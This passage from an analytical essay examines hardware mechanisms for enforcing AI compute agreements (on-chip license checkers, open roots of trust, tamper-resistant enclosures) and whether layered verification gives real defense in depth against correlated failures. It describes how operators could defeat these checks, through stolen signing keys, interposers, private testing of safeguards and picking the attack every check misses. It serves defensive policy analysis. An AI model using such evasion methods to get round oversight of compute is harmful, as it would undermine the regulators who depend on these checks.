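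The CNAS security module stops a chip that lacks current firmware or a valid license, and it does not need to know what the workload is. Licenses have to expire because an owner can block any "off" signal on its way to a chip. However, an attacker has to defeat only one module. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes scattering thousands of tiny license checkers across the chip instead. Each checker generates a random number, which the licensing authority signs. The checker verifies the signature and adds to an allowance that shrinks with every operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the checker stops doing some essential job, such as addition or routing data.

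Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. In the main design they store only a public key, so an attacker would have no secret to extract and would have to disable most of the blocks without ruining the chip. Ansari points out that the blocks are exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary. They also all rely on the authority's key, so a thief who took it could unlock every chip, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy would disable them all permanently. Petrie recommends backups, split custody and different keys for different batches, though each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

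A license shows only that somebody recently approved the chip. An open root of trust, such as Caliptra or OpenTitan, instead addresses outsiders' need to take a vendor's word for how its chips measure firmware. Because the design is public, a regulator's engineers could look for flaws themselves. The signing keys and the factory would still need protection, and the regulator would have to take some chips apart to confirm that they match the design.

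Openness doesn't rule out deliberate weaknesses either. Aarne and Petrie mention the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency weakened two public encryption standards. They expect deliberate weaknesses to be harder to spot in physical defenses, which engineers can't verify mathematically as they can some code. They propose that rival governments justify each design choice to one another.

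Governments that can't cooperate that closely could each supply their own root of trust. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, two rival blocs build guarantee processors to the same specification, every output passes through both, and the device locks if they disagree. A back door in one processor is useless without a matching one in the other, and a country outside both blocs only has to assume that the two aren't colluding. The part that compares the outputs still needs protection that both blocs trust, perhaps nested enclosures, one from each bloc. In Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures, security costs rise from 5% to 10% of the hardware's price.

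Suppose each of the two processors has an independent 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw that its maker can exploit. The chance that both do, which would let cheating through, is 0.25%. But a maker with such a flaw could also halt the device by making its own processor disagree, and the chance that at least one maker can do this is almost 10%. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and a majority vote, which puts both chances at about 0.7%. A mistake in the shared specification would still affect every processor.

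Of these steps, only the license is meant to let an authority stop a chip, and only the second root is meant to protect against a dishonest maker. An open root of trust is probably the easiest to adopt, since no one has to accept outside control.

### One break, many chips

Ansari considers a single guarantee processor easier to secure than scattered blocks, but calls it a single point of failure. A software flaw in that processor could unlock every device at once, whereas an operator attacking host memory has to open each server. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that finds such a flaw, unlocks its own chips, and then refuses to sign the fix while its rivals' chips stay locked.

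Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to model when cheating on an agreement pays. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth *W*, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *d*, and the chance that whoever cheats first wins is *p*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as *W*(1 − *d*)*p* is less than 1. With *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 10%, cheating pays only if *p* is above 74%. With *W* = 2, the threshold falls to about 56%. A secret flaw in enforced rules raises *p*, because the other side can't respond until it has freed its own chips. They therefore expect agreements that only verify compliance to be more stable, since a betrayed side can stop complying immediately.

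The enclosure is the weakest part of the argument. Baker and colleagues call the record of hardware security features "mixed at best", and find that most AI chips appear to lack basic precautions, such as having outside experts try to break them before release. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available.

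They reply that the cost of breaking into each device matters more than whether a break is possible. An operator hiding a large training run would have to open thousands of enclosures without leaving marks that a random inspection might find. This should deter an operator who fears discovery. But a government that openly abandons a treaty can expel the inspectors, and protection then depends on the enclosure destroying the chip in time.

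### Chips already sold

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced training for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Older chips would therefore stop being useful for that training 3.7 to 7.9 years after manufacturers start work. Their goal was large-scale deployment by 2027. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, supports flexHEG but lists older hardware among the problems of the transition.

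Aarne and Petrie would take a census of existing chips from manufacturers' records and recall some for refitting. They expect high coverage because a few large companies own most of the chips. The census would miss smuggled chips, however. The estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years also assumes that the largest training runs keep outgrowing old hardware. If 10^25 operations are enough to build a dangerous model, a developer could train one on 2,900 H100s in 100 days, and those chips would matter for much longer.

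### Control over other people's computers

Whoever issues licenses can shut down an owner for reasons unrelated to safety. Dalrymple's original concept was meant to prevent this. The device would enforce agreed rules without reporting to anyone, no authority would need to know who owned it, and the rules would forbid future rules that weakened these protections. Petrie and colleagues gave up much of this for early versions, for three reasons. A chip can't tell from the arithmetic it performs whether the user's intent is malicious. Imperfect enclosures have to be inspected, which requires a registry. And nobody has defined a "back door" precisely enough for a device to reject one automatically.

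Some designs give owners partial protection against having their chips shut off. A device that only verifies compliance leaves its owner free to refuse, though a government might punish the refusal. If a license from any one of several states is enough, an owner's chips would stop only if all of them refused, but one friendly government could then keep a smuggler in business. Devices could also always permit small clusters, but since nobody could revoke that permission, nobody could force owners to repair a flaw in it.

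## Do mechanisms at several layers add up to defense in depth?

Every design so far has at least one part that an operator might defeat, and the usual response is to add safeguards at other layers. Together they provide defense in depth only if an attacker who defeats one safeguard must still defeat another, and if no single event can defeat several of them.

Secure boot, attestation and Nvidia's verification service all check the firmware at site S. Together they provide defense in depth against an operator who tricks secure boot into accepting an altered file, because the operator still has to deceive the verifier. They don't provide it against somebody who could use all of Nvidia's signing keys, because that person could sign both the altered file and a matching set of reference values, and every check would then approve the file.

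### Layers that form a chain

Safeguards work in parallel if each could stop a violation by itself, so an attacker has to defeat them all. They work in series if the result depends on every one of them, so an attacker only has to defeat the weakest.

Many schemes that their designers call layered are arranged in series, so one compromised layer can defeat the whole scheme. In layered attestation, for example, a corrupted early stage can make every later measurement worthless. Adding stages to such a scheme gives an attacker more places to start.

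Ansari proposes a "layered governance architecture" that begins with domestic regulation, then adds enforcement between pairs of states, and finally treaty verification. Each layer builds on the one before it, so a later layer won't necessarily catch an earlier one's failure. If treaty inspectors relied on national records of who owns which chips, a false record in one country would mislead them too.

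Gomes calls a combination of hardware, software, institutional and liability measures "defense-in-depth" and maps them onto five threats. Against evasion of export controls, Gomes lists location limits on the chip, government enforcement and penalties for suppliers, but no software measure. The penalties work only after somebody has detected the evasion, so they fail if detection fails. Gomes argues that no layer covers every threat, which is a good reason to have several. But if only one layer covers a threat, nothing else counters that threat when the layer fails.

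### Three safeguards that each fail 10% of the time

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", then gives the arithmetic. If layers fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together 0.1% of the time.

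Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model when parts might fail for a common reason. It assumes that a fixed share of each part's failures, called beta, comes from a cause that hits all the parts at once. If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and beta is a fifth, each fails 2% of the time from the shared cause and 8% of the time for reasons of its own. The chance that all three fail is about 0.02 + 0.08³, or 2%, which is twenty times the 0.1% chance for independent safeguards.

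| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Most of the benefit comes from the second safeguard, and adding more after the third gains almost nothing. Halving the probability of the shared cause would lower the total failure probability for three safeguards to about 1.1%, a larger reduction than a hundred extra safeguards would give.

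Even 2% is optimistic if the operator can choose how to cheat. Suppose there are ten ways to cheat, and each safeguard misses 5% of attempts by nine of them and 55% of attempts by the tenth, for an average of 10%. Suppose also that for any given method the three safeguards miss independently. If operators picked methods at random, all three safeguards would miss about 1.7% of attempts. An operator who knows which method they all tend to miss will always use it, and will get past all three 17% of the time (0.55³), which is worse than the 10% average miss rate of a single safeguard.

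The operator can also buy the same servers, test in private which safeguards its method defeats, and act only when it is confident of defeating them all.

### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of independence comes from software. Engineers had proposed having separate teams write versions of a critical program and combining the outputs by vote, on the theory that the teams would make unrelated mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests and was then run on a million random inputs. The researchers checked the answers against another version that they had tested heavily.

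Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. Given how often each program failed, if the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times in the million. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together.

Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis turned up at both campuses. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several mistakes that others made. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes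 in the same places.

The experiment covered one small problem, and no program was longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations based on independence overstate the benefit of multiple versions, not that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method objected, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misstating their work. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence where the required failure rate is extremely low. The same difficulty applies to verification. To show that three layers miss only one violation in a thousand, a regulator would need thousands of realistic attempts to cheat, by people as capable as the real opponent.

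According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many implementations of one specification. Implementations written by the same model, or by models trained on much the same text, could easily share mistakes.

This result also matters for the proposal that two rival blocs each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The 0.25% chance that both processors contain an exploitable flaw assumes their flaws are independent. If joint flaws were ten times as common as independence implies, as joint failures were among the 27 programs, the chance would be 2.5%, still half the 5% chance for a single processor.

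### Differences that matter to the attacker

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply these lessons to deliberate attacks. They argue, against some security engineers, that probability still applies because the defender doesn't know which attack will come or when, and the probabilities express that uncertainty. They concede that nobody can use past data to estimate the chance of a one-off attack by a hostile government, but the mathematics is still useful for comparing designs.

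For two safeguards with average miss rates *a* and *b*, the chance that both miss the next attack is *ab* + *c*, where *c* is the covariance. It is positive when the two safeguards tend to miss the same attacks. For any two of the three safeguards in the example with ten methods, *ab* is 1% and *c* is 2.25%, so the chance that both miss is 3.25%. Covariance can be negative if each safeguard is strong where the other is weak. Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment on finding software faults in which combined methods did better than independence would predict.

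Designers can try to keep one attack from defeating several safeguards in three ways. Separation keeps safeguards apart, for example in different buildings, and can at best make their failures independent. Forced diversity requires safeguards to use different methods or come from different suppliers. In tailored diversity, designers learn which attacks defeat one safeguard and choose another that is strong against exactly those. The two best detectors may therefore make a worse pair than the best one and a mediocre one that catches different attacks.

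Using a second vendor's CPU to protect host memory at site S would be forced diversity, but it would achieve little because interposers have defeated both Intel's and AMD's protections. Surprise inspections are closer to tailored diversity, because an inspector might see an interposer that would not show up in any signed report. If the operator removed the interposer before the inspection, a seal on the case would have to provide evidence of the tampering.

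Littlewood and Strigini also show that the same equipment can be in parallel against one attack, where the attacker must defeat every component, and in series against another, where defeating one is enough. The internet depends on 13 root servers, and any one of them can keep the service going. A fire at one site leaves 12, and an attacker who has to guess a different password for each needs 13 times the effort. If all 13 run the same flawed software, the extra servers hardly slow the attacker down. If corrupting one server could subvert the whole set, the 13 become "effectively a series system". A regulator could create the same weakness by accepting a pass from any one of three verification services, because the operator would then need to corrupt only one.

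### One event, several safeguards

AI hardware has several shared causes of failure, and some of them cut across the layers that a regulator would want to count separately.

| Event | Safeguards that could fail together | What might still catch the violation |
|---|---|---|
| A government forces Nvidia to approve false evidence | GPU reports, reference values, Nvidia's verifier and Fleet Intelligence, plus the CPU's reports in a rack where Nvidia makes the CPUs | Inspectors, another vendor's evidence, or a whistleblower at Nvidia |
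| A thief copies several keys from one store | Secure boot, attestation, and licenses that firmware enforces | A registry of each GPU's public key, and electricity meters that the operator can't reach |
| Somebody finds a flaw in BMC firmware that many brands share | Power readings, hardware inventories and remote-access controls across those brands | The GPUs' own signed reports |
| The operator opens its servers | CPU reports, everything that relies on the host, and unsealed meters | GPU keys, if the chip resists probing, and surprise visits |
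| An AI tool finds flaws in several vendors' products in the same month | The advantage of buying from different vendors | Evidence that doesn't depend on firmware, such as seals and testimony |

The MSI breach, which exposed keys for well over a hundred products, shows that the second event is realistic. The last event is newer. Mixing vendors used to slow attackers down because they had to study each product separately. Moore's study of management controllers, which used language models on firmware from 40 vendors, suggests that attackers could now do this much faster.

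Defenders have the same tools, and Baker and colleagues expect code models to help find flaws in disclosed designs and prove chip designs correct. That might offset the help that attackers get if the operator wanted the flaws fixed, but the operator of site S may prefer to leave them.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues make the most developed case that AI verification can have real depth. They propose six "largely independent" layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement on large-scale AI by itself:

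- Security features in AI chips, which record and sign what the chips did.
- Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing between chips, so that a verifier can compare it with the work the operator declared.
- Analog sensors, which measure such things as power draw. The verifier would also rerun short stretches of the declared work on chips it trusts.
- Programs that protect and reward whistleblowers.
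- Interviews of employees.
- Intelligence gathering by states.

A verifier must check four things: that declared work happened as declared, that the work follows the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden stock of chips. Failing at any one of these lets a cheater through, and a cheater will pick the one the verifier does worst. Six layers therefore help only if more than one of them covers that task.

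Baker and colleagues grouped mechanisms with similar assumptions into layers. They didn't measure how often the layers fail together, and nobody could yet, since most of the technology doesn't exist. But they list each layer's assumptions, and comparing those lists allows a rough judgment of how likely the layers in each of the 15 pairs are to fail together.

| Pair | What could defeat both | Independent? |
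|---|---|---|
| Chip features and network taps | The chip vendor, which would have to redesign hardware for the strongest taps; encryption between chips can also blind a tap | Partly |
| Chip features and analog sensors | A back door in the chip, if the verifier reruns work on the same model | Mostly |
| Network taps and analog sensors | Corruption of the trusted computers that analyze the data from both | Partly |
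| Any of those three with whistleblowers, interviews or intelligence (nine pairs) | A technical attack that needs very few people | Mostly |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | A small, loyal team | Hardly |
| Whistleblowers and intelligence | The same team, though a state can also intercept messages or break into computers | Partly |
| Interviews and intelligence | The same team, with the same exception | Partly |

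Taps and sensors also appear to share one method for checking that declared models follow the rules, which is to test the models on separate trusted chips. A verifier who uses the same type of chip as the operator for these tests could partly protect itself by asking the operator to convert the code to other hardware, or by emulating the chip in software. One expert estimated that emulation would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

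The nine pairs that combine a technical layer with a human one are the strongest part of the scheme, because defeating the technology usually requires people. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Another estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students, so a verifier might be able to contact most of the leading ones.

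The human layers add more protection when more people are involved in a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a violation, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would do so. For a team of 20, the chance would be 18%. A government could lower it further by choosing the 20 for their loyalty and watching them closely, which would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews.

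Baker and colleagues acknowledge that automation is pushing in this direction. They suggest requiring AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Someone could remove that behavior, but doing so would involve at least one more person who might reveal the violation.

The technical layers overlap least on hidden chips, the route a cheater would most want to take. The technical defenses against them are records of each chip's movements and hardware that blocks unapproved work. Old chips lack the new hardware and their records may have gaps, so all three technical layers have trouble with a warehouse of H100s bought years ago, and the human layers would have to find it.

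Six independent layers that each missed 10% of violations would together miss one in a million. The six layers here behave more like three groups: the chips, the devices around them, and people. Three independent groups that each missed 10% would together miss one in a thousand, and perhaps only one group works against hidden chips.

### Three kinds of attacker

How much defense in depth a regulator needs depends on the opponent, and Ansari's taxonomy sorts opponents into three tiers. Commercial firms trying to avoid fees or reporting would mostly attack the logic, such as by modifying poorly protected firmware or disguising a workload. Well-funded groups outside government could also attack selected chips physically, by measuring power use to recover keys or disturbing the voltage during a license check. States could cut into chips, edit their circuits and probe their wiring.

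Ansari argues that attacks on individual chips don't scale, because editing thousands one by one is implausible even for a state. The greater danger from states is a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect a whole production run. Such a back door is a shared cause of failure, and the verifier's own test machines would have it too if they used the same chips.

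The proposal to scatter thousands of license checkers across a chip provides redundancy without diversity. An attacker with a laser has to disable the checkers one at a time, but one flaw in their common design would let an attacker bypass them all. Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per checker leaves enough room for defenses against power measurements and voltage faults, which have taken up a lot of space in payment cards.

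Ansari's recommended standard follows from the tiers. Cheating should cost commercial firms and other private groups more than compliance, and a state's tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find. This is reasonable, but the tiers look too neat now that cheap interposers let an ordinary company physically attack a server's CPU. Extracting a key from a GPU's silicon remains much harder, but a regulator shouldn't assume that commercial operators will limit themselves to software attacks.

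*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is another taxonomy, covering verification and enforcement for international agreements. It assumes that each of its main sub-problems has a working solution, and it lists active concealment among the topics that need more study. Its estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with the power of 10,000 H100s rests on a single analysis. A 100-day training run at the European threshold would need less than a third as many H100s.

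### Are weak layers worth adding?

Supporters of many imperfect layers can point out that correlated safeguards are still more reliable than a single one. In the beta-factor example, going from one safeguard to three cuts failures from 10% to 2%. Littlewood and Strigini also note that the multi-version programs were on average much more reliable than single versions, despite shared mistakes.

Weak layers help most when each one adds a chance of catching a violation. Three checks that each have an independent 30% chance of detecting a violation will together detect 66% of them. Evading one check can also make a violation easier for another to detect. Baker and colleagues give the example of a developer who hides a data center from satellites by building it underwater. Few companies know how to do that, and their staff would become potential witnesses.

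The first argument against weak layers is that they can add new vulnerabilities to the system. A tap or sensor is another device with its own firmware, and Baker and colleagues warn that somebody could design one with hidden functions for spying or sabotage. They propose open designs, physical scans and strict limits on what the devices can transmit. The BMC shows the risk of adding a device without such precautions. It exists to help manage the server, but attackers can also use it to break in.

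More layers also produce more false alarms. Suppose each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest sites a year. If any one alarm triggers an investigation, the regulator will investigate about 143 of every 1,000 honest sites. Requiring two alarms reduces that to about 7 in 1,000, but the chance of noticing a real violation falls from 66% to 22%. Checks that all draw on the operator's telemetry are even worse, because one false reading can keep all three from raising an alarm.

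False confidence is harder to quantify. Ansari warns that proposals that ignore adversaries can create a false sense of security and delay better ones. When Supermicro dismissed the test key in its root of trust, it relied on other checks that a researcher later bypassed.

Weak layers are worth adding when they fail for different reasons and each can raise an alarm on its own. Layers that share a vendor, a key store or an operator increase confidence more than they increase protection. A regulator should count these overlapping layers as one when it decides how often to inspect, and it should require repairs to each layer as though the others didn't exist.
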